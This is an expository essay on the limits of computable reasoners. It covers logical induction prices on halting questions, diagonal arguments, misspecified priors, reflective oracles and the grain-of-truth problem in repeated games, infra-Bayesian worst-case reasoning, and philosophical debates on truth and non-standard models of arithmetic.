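Suppose a program searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the program never stops. But then, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove that it never stops.

The prices in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems require in the long run.

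| Day n | "It never stops" | "It stops" | "It stops within 2^n steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| 1,000 | $0.55 | $0.44 | $0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.79 | $0.21 | $0.001 |
| Limit | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0 |

The prices on the first day are incoherent because "it stops" costs less than "it stops within two steps". A trader can profit by buying the first and selling the second. Opportunities like this must eventually disappear. Each sentence's price must also converge, because if it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, the prices are coherent probabilities.

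The last column falls to zero because a trader can sell those shares and wait for the program to run past the limit. The same holds for any computable function of n in place of 2^n, however fast it grows.

But the price of "it stops" cannot approach zero. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. The axioms never refute "it stops", so there is always a plausible world in which all these shares pay out. If the price approached zero, the trader could buy any number of shares, with no limit on its possible gains. By the same argument, the price of "it never stops" cannot approach zero, so neither price can approach a dollar.

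The limiting prices give "it stops within k steps" probability zero for every k, but give "it stops" a probability of 20%, which violates Gaifman's condition. The 20% comes from worlds in which the program stops after a number of steps larger than every ordinary whole number. The axioms don't rule out such worlds.

Someone who uses trial and error would answer "it never stops" from the start and always be right. The logical inductor's price will never approach certainty unless somebody adds an axiom such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Garrabrant and colleagues show that updating the prices on a new axiom gives another logical inductor. But the new axioms leave other halting questions open, such as whether a search for contradictions in them ever stops.

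### Programs that stop, and how long it takes to learn that they do

Logical induction does better than trial and error on programs that run for a long time and then stop. Suppose a simple procedure writes a new program every day. The first takes an hour to stop, the second a century, and later ones far longer. Trial and error gives the wrong answer for each program until it stops. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth program stops" approaches one dollar as n grows, even though the nth program may run for much longer than n days.

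If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time and make at least 10 cents when the program stopped. If the procedure instead writes only programs that provably never stop, the price of "the nth program stops" approaches zero. The same method therefore succeeds on both kinds of procedure, whereas a reasoner who believed that every program stops would succeed only on the first.

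None of these theorems specifies how long the learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds" and describe their algorithm as impractical. They also prove that replacing a logical inductor's prices with nonsense on finitely many days still yields a logical inductor, so the definition guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

For their algorithm, we can calculate a limit on how many bets it loses to a trader. The combined trader gains less than one dollar, and the weighted limits on individual traders' losses add up to two dollars. A trader with weight 1/2^20 can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^20 dollars, or about $3.1 million. If it makes 10 cents on each winning bet, it can win at most about 31 million times. But it may have to wait for one program to stop before it can afford to bet on another, and the prices can stay wrong while it waits.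 If the programs run long enough, even a few dozen payouts could take longer than the age of the universe.

No program can compute in general how close a price is to its limit. If one could, the limiting prices would be computable, but they are coherent probabilities, which are never computable. Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities useless for finite beings. They accept that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but point out that those results often come with a rate of convergence. This criticism applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. The daily prices, however, are available and may be useful before anyone can prove how accurate they are.

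### Belief in a halting device

Sentences can also describe observations that the axioms don't mention, such as "the nth lamp is green". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting probabilities for finite records of such observations dominate the universal mixture, but not vice versa.

In the case of the person's box, "The lamps are right about every program" is a single sentence consistent with the axioms, so its limiting probability is above zero and stays above zero after any finite record of correct lamps. The universal mixture, by contrast, gives probability zero to a halting device.

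The limiting prices even give a positive probability to the existence of a box that decides every sentence of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem implies that no single sentence of arithmetic defines what such a box must do. But a program can print an endless list of sentences, each stating that one of the box's lamps is green exactly if a particular sentence of arithmetic is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any consistent list a program can print has a positive limiting probability of being true as a whole.

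This goes some way towards the prior Dai wanted, but it has two limitations. First, in some of the worlds where the box is "right about every program", the search for a contradiction in arithmetic stops, so its lamp is green. The theorem doesn't guarantee a positive probability for the actual halting sequence, because no program can list all the programs that never stop. Second, nobody can use the limiting prices directly. The person has to forecast with the prices available on a given day. A program computes those prices, so Putnam's argument still gives a computable sequence that she fails to predict.

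### Which truths a computable process can reach

Suppose a computable process assigns a number to each sentence every day. The process is right in the limit about a sentence if the number eventually stays above 1/2 when the sentence is true, or below 1/2 when it is false. If the process is right in the limit about every sentence in some collection, we can answer "true" whenever the number is above 1/2 and "false" otherwise. This is a trial-and-error method, so the truths in the collection must be limit-computable. A process can therefore be right in the limit about every halting question, but not about every question of whether a program halts on every input.

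For any given process, we can construct a sentence on which it fails. Let r be a program that contains a copy of its own text and follows these steps when given a number k:

1. Run the process, starting from day k, to find its number for the sentence "r stops on every input".
2. If the number is below 1/2, stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next day and check again.

If the process's number eventually stays above 1/2, say from day 500 on, then r never stops on input 500, so the sentence is false. If the number eventually stays below 1/2, then r stops on every input, so the sentence is true. The process therefore never settles on the right side of 1/2. The same argument applies to every computable process, including logical inductors, however long each day's calculation takes, so no computable process converges to the truth about all of arithmetic.

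Coherence is also difficult for a process that is right about every halting question. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can have coherent limiting probabilities and also become certain of every true generalisation whose instances a program can check, such as "this program never stops". Logical induction gives up this certainty so that its limiting probabilities are coherent.

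The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) presents a related result by Sawin and Demski. Suppose a process's probability for every true sentence of the form "this program never stops on this input" approaches 1. If a program never stops on some input, such as 7, the process becomes certain of that. To be consistent, it must then give "this program stops on every input" a probability that approaches 0.

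If every true sentence of this second kind had a limiting probability of at least 1%, we could tell the true ones from the false ones by trial and error, answering "true" whenever the current probability was above 0.5%. No trial-and-error method can do this, so some true sentences must have a limiting probability below 1%. The same argument works for any positive threshold. A person who relies on trial and error for halting questions must therefore accept some inconsistency in her other probabilities, leave some of them unsettled forever, or become almost certain that some program never stops on some input when it actually stops on every input.

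## Reasoners whose world is more complex than they are

Even a computable world is too complex for a bounded reasoner if it contains something that computes a little more than she can, and a world with other reasoners usually does.

### The diagonal argument with a time limit

Suppose the person's forecasting program may spend at most n² steps on the nth entry of a sequence, and she forecasts 50% whenever it runs out of time. A second program can build a sequence against her by Putnam's method. It runs her program on the entries so far, cuts it off after n² steps, and adds whichever entry she considered less likely, so she never gives the actual next entry a probability above 50%.

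The second program runs her program once per entry and does a little bookkeeping, so it needs more time than she does. Producing the first thousand entries takes 1² + 2² + ... + 1,000² steps, or about 334 million, plus the bookkeeping. If her limit were somewhat above n³ steps, she could run the second program and predict every entry. But the same method would then produce another sequence on which she would fail, and computing that one would take roughly n⁴ steps.

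Podnieks's predictor avoids Putnam's argument because it runs forever on some records. A forecaster with a time limit can't avoid the argument this way, since she always gives a forecast when her time is up.

The person also has difficulty modelling herself. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning, explained why in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Someone who hears a prediction of what she will do can do the opposite. A reasoner also has to work with all her hypotheses, so each must take less computation than she does as a whole. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay that introduces Kosoy's ideas, calls this problem irreflexivity.

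A reader of the essay doubted that irreflexivity always prevents learning. Suppose a device takes a graph (a set of dots, some joined by lines) and displays a number. On one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of dots that are all joined to each other. On another, it is the size of the largest group in which no two dots are joined. No known method calculates either number quickly for every large graph. But the person can enter a graph of 100 dots with every pair joined, for which the first hypothesis predicts 100 and the second predicts 1. As with the halting-time display, she can test the hypotheses even though she can't derive most of their predictions.

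A reply to this comment accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It argued that if a reasoner can feasibly learn which of her hypotheses is true, she can nearly always calculate what each one predicts. It also said it was extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that included an exact description of the real universe.

### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

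If a Bayesian's prior gives the true world a positive probability, her forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. This guarantee no longer applies if the prior is misspecified, meaning that it gives the true world probability zero.

The harm from a wrong assumption depends on the world. Suppose the person again uses the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), which assumes she is watching a coin with a fixed bias. If heads and tails simply alternate, her forecasts converge to 1/2, and no coin with a different bias would fit the record better. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a worse case, in which one head is followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last.

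| Run just finished | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Her probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

Her forecasts swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and at the end of every run she favours the outcome that is about to stop occurring. Her probabilities for the coin's bias never settle either, although she becomes more and more certain. After 20 runs, or about a million tosses, she is practically sure that the bias is within 0.002 of 1/3, and after the next run she is just as sure that it is within 0.002 of 2/3.

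The log-loss bound still holds, so she does nearly as well as the best coin, but here every coin does badly. Over the first 20 runs, her total loss is about 963,000 bits. A forecaster who gave each toss a 99% probability of matching the one before would lose about 15,000 bits.

The person could add this forecaster's rule to her hypotheses. But she can only add rules she has time to run, and the diagonal argument always gives a world outside her list. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesians have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because all their hypotheses do. She added that misspecified priors sometimes have guarantees in worlds whose statistics settle down over time, but she considers it a very strong assumption that the real world is like this.

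### Worlds that contain other Bayesians

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time and each knows the other's source code. If each tried to predict the other by running it, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither would ever choose.

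*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that giving a reasoner a halting device would not help, because the reasoner still couldn't predict every opponent who also has one.

Players who can't simulate each other might still learn from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. They called this condition a grain of truth. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

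A grain of truth is hard to arrange. For example, suppose each player considers every program that chooses its move within one second. To find her best move, a player has to run millions of these programs and weigh their predictions, which takes much longer than a second, so neither player's strategy is among those the other considers. Allowing more time per program doesn't help, because each player then needs more time as well. Two players who use universal mixtures have the same problem.

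Some small sets of strategies avoid the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the example set cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, her best reply is also in the set. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, her best reply may fall outside the set. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to a player's beliefs about which of those strategies her opponent is using.

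### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues described a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same device. Each question is whether a given program prints 1 with a probability greater than some fraction p. The device must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the device may answer at random, with any odds.

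The last rule prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program itself prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the device returns "yes" and 1 if it returns "no". If the device returns "yes" with probability a, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If a is greater than 1/2, the program prints 1 less than half the time. The device must then always answer "no", so a would be 0.
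- If a is less than 1/2, the program prints 1 more than half the time. The device must then always answer "yes", so a would be 1.
- If a is exactly 1/2, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and the device may answer at random.

The device therefore has to answer this question by tossing a fair coin. If it could only give fixed answers, none would be correct.

The same idea explains why a reflective oracle exists. Start with any table that lists the probability of a "yes" for each question and the probability of printing 1 for each program. The rules determine which new tables this table permits. In the example, if a is below 1/2, its new value must be 1; if a is above 1/2, its new value must be 0; and if a is exactly 1/2, its new value can be anything from 0 to 1. Because ties permit the whole range, the permitted values never jump from one end of the range to the other. Under these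 conditions, a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table permits itself, and this table describes a reflective oracle.

A player can use the oracle to choose her move in matching pennies. She writes a program that prints 1 with a probability of

(expected win from heads − expected win from tails + 1)/2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. For example, if the second player chose heads 60% of the time, the first player would expect 60 cents from heads and 40 cents from tails. The program would print 1 with probability 0.6, so the oracle would answer "yes" and she would always choose heads. But the second player uses the same oracle and would then always choose tails. The only consistent outcome is that both players are indifferent and the oracle's random answers make each choose heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and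 colleagues proved that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle produces it.

### What a reflective oracle cannot reveal

A person can't solve the halting problem by writing a program that runs another program and prints 1 if that program stops, then asking a reflective oracle whether the first program prints 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. If the second program stops, the oracle must answer "yes". If it never stops, the first program prints nothing, and the oracle may answer either way, because Fallenstein and colleagues' rules for programs that might not finish would require a "no" here only if the first program printed 0 with a probability greater than 1/2. A "yes" therefore doesn't show whether the second program stops.

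Leike and colleagues proved that no cleverer question would work for every reflective oracle. They first showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, because a program can find it by searching through partial tables. At stage k, the program considers tables that answer the first k questions with probabilities in steps of 1/2^k, and runs the programs in those questions for k steps each. It keeps a table in which it has found no broken rule so far and tries to extend it, returning to an earlier choice if no extension works. Each stage has only finitely many choices, so each part of the table eventually stops changing.

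Suppose programs could use this oracle to solve the halting problem. They could then calculate any limit-computable quantity, including the oracle's own answer probabilities. So a program could calculate how the oracle would answer a question about that program and do the opposite, without asking the question. The program's output would no longer depend on chance, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

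A reflective oracle is therefore less informative than a halting device, but no program can replace it.

### A large set of strategies with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for worlds that programs with access to a particular oracle can produce, including every computable world. Some of these programs run forever without choosing their next output, and the oracle's answers determine how to share out the missing probability. A player can then list all the programs and form a mixture of them, which a program with the oracle can also produce. Her best reply to the mixture is also such a program, because she can compare moves as in matching pennies. She therefore considers some worlds that contain other Bayesians as powerful as she is.

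Players who also have to learn the rules of the game may never reach an equilibrium, even if they consider the true world possible. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who give the true world a positive probability but don't know what game they are playing. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could do better by changing her moves. But each player's prior makes it very probable that any departure from her routine would leave her with nothing forever, so neither ever tries one, and they never reach an equilibrium.

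Players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. Each player picks one hypothesis at random, according to her current probabilities, and acts as if it were true for a while before picking again. Leike and colleagues proved that when players do this in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given small margin of her best reply approaches 1 over time. The strategies these players use are limit-computable.

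In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that this earlier work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesians who know the game. They constructed a suitable set of strategies that contains every computable one, and proved that such players almost certainly come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game, even if they don't know that their opponents are Bayesians.

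Earlier results had suggested this was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that if we change the payoffs by small random amounts, rational players of games like matching pennies almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other. A rational player randomises only if her options are exactly equally good, and a random change almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only countably many possibilities, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the options exactly equally good. But their theorem assumes computable payoffs, and a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range is uncomputable with probability 1.

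The players also have to share one oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right. Either choice is an equilibrium, so there is a reflective oracle for each. If the drivers consult different oracles, they may crash. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify assuming a shared oracle for people in general, but they speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

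### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Alex Appel took a different approach, called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world. They wanted to prove guarantees about how an AI system would behave in a world too complex for the system to model. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, illustrates the approach with a sequence in which every other entry is 0.

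In the simplest form of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, meaning it contains the limits of sequences of its members. For a single coin toss, the set might contain every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. Economists and decision theorists already used sets like this, which they called imprecise probability.

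Suppose the even-numbered entries of a sequence are all 0 and the odd-numbered ones follow the halting sequence. The hypothesis "the even-numbered entries are 0" is the set of all probability assignments that give this statement probability 1. Some treat the odd entries as fair coin tosses, some make them all 1, and one makes them follow the halting sequence. A reasoner can state and use the hypothesis even though no program can list all the odd entries.

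If she instead averaged the assignments in the set, she would get a single assignment that makes forecasts about the odd entries. A computable Bayesian can't avoid making such forecasts, and some sequence of odd entries will make them fail. The scaled universal mixture would learn the even entries whatever the odd ones were, but she can't run it.

### Choosing for the worst case

To choose between plans, an infra-Bayesian works out the expected payoff of each plan under every assignment in the set. She judges the plan by the lowest of these payoffs and chooses the plan for which it is highest. If she is considering several sets, with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the value of a plan is

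w₁ × (its lowest expected payoff in set 1) + w₂ × (its lowest expected payoff in set 2) + ...

Suppose the person's only hypothesis is that the even entries are 0, and she may bet on each of the first 100 entries, winning $1.10 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. She bets on 0 for the 50 even entries and is certain to win $55. She doesn't bet on the odd entries, because each of the two possible bets loses under some assignment in the set.

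A Bayesian would bet on the odd entries too. Whatever her prior, she gives at least one of the two outcomes a probability of 1/2 or more, and she expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on that outcome. If the odd entries are fair coin tosses, she wins $2.50 more on average than the infra-Bayesian. But if someone who can predict her bets sets each odd entry to the opposite value, she loses $50 on the odd entries and ends up with $5.

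The essay on what is inadequate about Bayesianism gives an example in which the infra-Bayesian knows all the relevant odds but not how her opponent behaves. The answers to two questions are independent, and each has an even chance of being "yes". The opponent, Omega, knows the answers, can predict the player's bets, and chooses which question to ask. The stakes are the same as before. If the player bets, she has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega asks one that she gets wrong, so she loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian whose set allows for every way of choosing the question refuses to bet.

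A player with a secret coin could do better than refuse. If she waits for the question and then tosses the coin to pick her answer, she is right half the time whatever Omega asks, and wins 5 cents on average. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only plans without random choices, because they don't want to assume a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can read or influence. A player can still use a coin, but she has to treat it as part of the world and consider that it might be biased or that Omega might see it.

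### Updating and the cost of caution

Infra-Bayesians can't simply update every assignment in the set by Bayes' rule. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with an example. A person sees the result of a fair coin toss, then says "heads" or "tails". In the first world, she gets 1 point if she names the side that came up and nothing otherwise. In the second, she gets half a point if the coin lands tails, whatever she says. If it lands heads, she gets 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". She doesn't know which world she is in and has no probabilities for them.

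When the coin lands tails, she should say "tails", since this helps in the first world and makes no difference in the second. That leaves two plans.

| Plan | Expected points in the first world | Expected points in the second world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, she prefers to always say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads and she considers only what can still happen. Saying "heads" gets 1 point in the first world and nothing in the second, while saying "tails" gets nothing in the first and 1 point in the second. Both answers now have a worst case of zero, so she no longer has a reason to follow her plan. To keep her choices consistent, she has to remember how many points she would have got in each world, on average, from the outcome that didn't happen. Kosoy and Appel therefore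 extended their hypotheses to include this information, which makes the mathematics much more complicated.

Worst-case reasoning also makes an infra-Bayesian give up gains she could probably have had. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever chooses the worst case "Murphy", and note that an infra-Bayesian will do better than her guaranteed minimum if nothing is really working against her. But she still chooses as if Murphy were working against her. If every plan might end in the same disaster, the worst case doesn't help her choose between them, even if the disaster is far less likely under some plans than others.

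Making the set smaller reduces this drawback but increases the risk of leaving out the true world. If entry 1,000,000 is a 1, the hypothesis that all the even entries are 0 is false, and a reasoner who considered only that hypothesis has a misspecified prior again. She could have used a larger set, in which each even entry is 0 with probability at least 99%, regardless of the earlier entries. Each bet on an even entry would then have a guaranteed expected value of about $1.08 instead of $1.10, but one exception would not refute the hypothesis.

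## What truth and correspondence can mean for a computable reasoner

The person's belief that her box is a halting device could be true even though no program can derive all the answers it implies. This is easy to accept if truth depends only on how the world is. But some philosophers define truth by what people would eventually find out, and no computable reasoner can find out everything.

### Three accounts of one sentence

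Let p be the program that searches for a proof that 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and suppose the axioms are consistent. Then p never stops, but the axioms can't prove this. A person may still believe that p never stops.

On the correspondence view, her belief is true because p is still running after one step, after two steps, and so on for every number of steps. A program can check each of these facts, although nobody can check them all. She can hold the belief without listing them, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone can prove it.

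It is less clear what the sentence corresponds to. Any real computer that runs p will eventually break down, so the facts seem to be about numbers rather than machines. In *Logical Pinpointing*, Yudkowsky observes that working out facts about numbers feels like comparing a statement with something "out there", much as people compare "the sky is blue" with the sky. But the two kinds of truth seem different to him.

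Deflationists think there is little more to truth than the equivalence between "'p never stops' is true" and "p never stops". They agree that a person who believes p never stops is right if p never stops, but they don't think any further relation between her belief and the facts needs explaining.

These equivalences don't help her prove anything about p. Suppose she adds the word "true" to her language, with one equivalence as a new axiom for each sentence of arithmetic. A proof can use only finitely many of the new axioms, and arithmetic can already define truth for any finite list of sentences, so she can't prove any new sentence of arithmetic. She could add stronger axioms about truth, such as "a sentence of the form 'A and B' is true if and only if A and B are both true". If she has such axioms for every kind of compound sentence, and can use the word "true" in proofs by induction, she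 can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, she can then prove that p never stops. But she can't use this larger set of axioms to prove that 0 = 1 doesn't follow from the larger set itself.

The philosopher Charles Peirce held that a belief is true if people would settle on it after investigating for long enough. Douven, Horsten and Romeijn (2010), in *Probabilist Antirealism*, classify him as an antirealist, but note that he accepted classical logic, in which "A or not A" holds for every sentence A. "p never stops" is also true on Peirce's account, because investigators could give that answer from the start and would never have to change it, even though they would never have a proof.

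### Truths that inquiry does not settle

The accounts disagree about harder sentences. Suppose a community of computable reasoners investigates forever and shares all its results. A single program could do the same work, so there are truths of arithmetic on which the community never settles.

As with any computable process, there is a program r that follows the community's verdicts on the sentence "r stops on every input" and keeps the community from settling on the correct one. If the community settles on "yes", r runs forever on some input, so the sentence is false. If the community settles on "no" or keeps changing its verdict forever, r stops on every input, so the sentence is true.

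A Peircean who identifies truth with this community's final verdict has a problem in each case. If the community settles on "yes", the Peircean has to call "r stops on every input" true even though r runs forever on input 500. The community may discover by trial and error that r never stops on that input, and then two Peircean truths contradict each other. If the verdict keeps changing, neither "r stops on every input" nor its denial is true, although the community will eventually see r stop on any particular input. A Peircean who accepts classical logic must then say that "A or not A" is true while neither half is. Some antirealists avoid this by giving up classical logic.

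The community could settle this sentence if it had a halting device. It would use the device to check whether r stops on each input in turn, and would answer "yes" until the device returned a "no". So on the Peircean account, whether a sentence about programs is true could depend on whether the physical world contains a halting device.

The account also has trouble with the box itself. No program can verify in the limit that a two-lamp box is always right, but a program can decide in the limit whether a halting-time display is. A computable community could therefore be counted on to settle whether the display is always right, but not whether the box is, although both devices answer the same questions.

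The Peircean's strongest reply is to idealise the investigators without simply assuming that they know the truth. Douven and colleagues describe rational investigators whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and who are certain of every logical truth. If they also accept the axioms of arithmetic and obey Gaifman's condition, they are certain of every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues give a similar result for sentences about observations. Once an investigator assigns probabilities to finite records, such as "the first three lamps are green", the rules determine her probability for every other sentence, including "every lamp is right".

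With investigators like these, Peirce's account and the correspondence view agree about arithmetic. But no formula of arithmetic defines their beliefs, and no program can reach those beliefs even by trial and error. The Peircean can still define truth as ideal rational belief, but truth is then just as far beyond a computable reasoner as it is on the correspondence view. Gaifman's condition concerns the first n numbers as n grows, so the reply also takes for granted which numbers there are, and someone could doubt whether a finite mind can grasp that.

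### Steps beyond every ordinary number

When the person says a program stops, she means after some ordinary finite number of steps. Her axioms don't guarantee this meaning, because they are also true of collections other than the ordinary finite numbers.

A model of Peano arithmetic is a collection of objects, with addition and multiplication operations, that satisfies all the axioms. Suppose we add a new name, c, and an endless list of axioms: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on. As *O Tennenbaum* (Sheffield, 2023) explains, each proof has finite length, so it can use only finitely many axioms. A proof that uses only the first thousand new axioms can't reach a contradiction, because c could be 1,000. The same is true of any finite number of them, so the Peano axioms and the new ones are consistent together. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent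 list of axioms has a model, so some model of Peano arithmetic contains an object greater than every ordinary number.

These models are non-standard. They contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by further objects such as c − 1, c, c + 1 and 2c. The sentence "p stops" is true in some of them, because the axioms don't refute it. In those models, p stops at a step larger than any ordinary number.

Adding more axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the argument about c would still work even if the person accepted every true sentence of arithmetic. She also can't add an axiom stating that every number is ordinary, because no formula of arithmetic holds for exactly the ordinary numbers in a non-standard model. If one did, it would hold for 0, and for n + 1 whenever it held for n, so by induction it would hold for every number, including c.

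In 1963 the philosopher Michael Dummett discussed what this kind of result implies about meaning. As Wright (1994) explains the worry, if people have a definite idea of the whole numbers that no systematic description captures, then what they mean seems to go beyond anything they do with the words. Wright points out that the worry depends on assuming that every sentence of arithmetic is true or false whether or not anyone can tell. A philosopher could give up that assumption and still accept that arithmetic has a subject matter.

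### Does being able to add help?

In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum announced a theorem that seems to offer a way out. No program can add or multiply the numbers of any non-standard model of Peano arithmetic, even if we label them 0, 1, 2, and so on to let the program refer to them.

The proof uses the fact that one non-standard number can store infinitely many answers. Peano arithmetic proves that for every m there is a number that, for each n up to m, is divisible by the nth prime exactly when the nth program prints 0 and stops within m steps. In a non-standard model, we can let m be c and call the resulting number d.

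If a program could add in this model, it could test whether d is divisible by 3 by searching for a number x such that x + x + x equals d or falls short of d by 1 or 2. The same method works for every ordinary prime, so the program could answer "yes" for every program that prints 0 and stops, and "no" for every program that prints 1 and stops. No program can do this, because another program could use it to get the answer about itself and then print the opposite digit.

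Leon Horsten and Volker Halbach used Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how people can refer to the ordinary numbers. Children learn a method for adding, so our addition is computable. By the theorem, the numbers we add must then be the ordinary ones. If this argument works, being computable is an advantage, because a reasoner's ability to calculate would give her number words the right meaning.

Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, accept the theorem but argue that it would not convince anyone who really doubts that we have a definite idea of "finite". That person will have the same doubt about "computable", because an operation is computable if a computer can carry it out in a finite number of steps for any input. Button and Smith compare the argument from the theorem with a much simpler one. A model is standard if every number in it has only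 finitely many numbers below it, so we could argue that our numbers are standard because counting down from any of them ends after finitely many steps. This argument obviously assumes that we already understand "finitely many".

Halbach and Horsten anticipated part of this objection, and based their argument on people's practical ability to manipulate signs instead of a mathematical definition of computability. Button and Smith reply that in practice people can add only fairly small numbers. To cover larger ones, we have to talk about what people could do in principle, which again means in any finite number of steps.

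Tennenbaum's theorem may also depend on the choice of logic. Maia (2019), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*, examines the theorem's significance using inconsistent models, in which some sentences are both true and false. Some of these models have only finitely many numbers, so a program can do addition in them with a lookup table.

Button and Smith doubt there is a genuine problem. The sceptic describes non-standard models by contrasting them with the standard one, so she relies on the understanding of it that she denies we have. She could instead argue that the realist's own beliefs lead to trouble. But they think she would then really be asking how people can refer to abstract objects at all.

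The difficulty is no worse for a computable reasoner than for anyone else. Some non-standard models agree with the ordinary numbers on every sentence of arithmetic. Even a person who could solve the halting problem would get only answers that fit both the ordinary numbers and these models.

### Talking about every set

Yudkowsky's *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* and *Second-Order Logic* discuss a different solution. Standard Peano arithmetic uses first-order logic, in which "for all" ranges only over numbers. In second-order logic, "for all" can also range over *sets* of numbers, so induction can be a single axiom: any set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number. The ordinary numbers form such a set, so there can be no other numbers. First-order arithmetic has a separate induction axiom for each property its language can express, and being an ordinary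 number is not one of those properties.

*Second-Order Logic* stresses that the first-order axioms still exclude a great deal. For instance, they prove that there are infinitely many primes, so this is true in every model, including the non-standard ones.

The second-order solution works only if "every set" has a definite meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic*, the phrase might have one fixed meaning, which takes certain mathematical concepts for granted, or a range of possible meanings. If the meaning can vary, some models leave out the set of ordinary numbers, which makes non-standard numbers possible again.

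In *Accounting for Numbers*, Steven Landsburg objected to Yudkowsky's approach. He argued that people have to understand what second-order axioms mean before they can work out what follows from them, so reasoning with the axioms can't be what gives them their meaning. In his view, Yudkowsky had replaced the problem of explaining numbers with the problem of explaining sets.

*One More Problem* (2013) raises a related puzzle. We can reinterpret any system of proof as a first-order theory, so it is unclear how people manage to mean anything more. The puzzle is especially clear for a computable reasoner that talks about "every set", because its rules of proof work equally well whether the phrase has its fixed meaning or a narrower one. If the reasoner does mean every set, something besides those rules must explain why.

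### Programs as worlds or as methods

There is a similar dispute about what a reasoner who uses Solomonoff's prior believes. The prior divides probability among programs, which can be interpreted as representing either possible worlds or methods of prediction.

If the programs are possible worlds, the reasoner is certain that some program generates her observations, perhaps using coin tosses. She is wrong if she keeps watching a device that goes through the list of all programs and correctly reports whether each one halts. Her prior also rules out her own existence, because no program can calculate the exact mixture she uses.

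If the programs are methods, the reasoner assumes nothing about the world. Yudkowsky's defence of the prior relies on this reading, and the log-loss bound supports that reading because the bound holds on every sequence.

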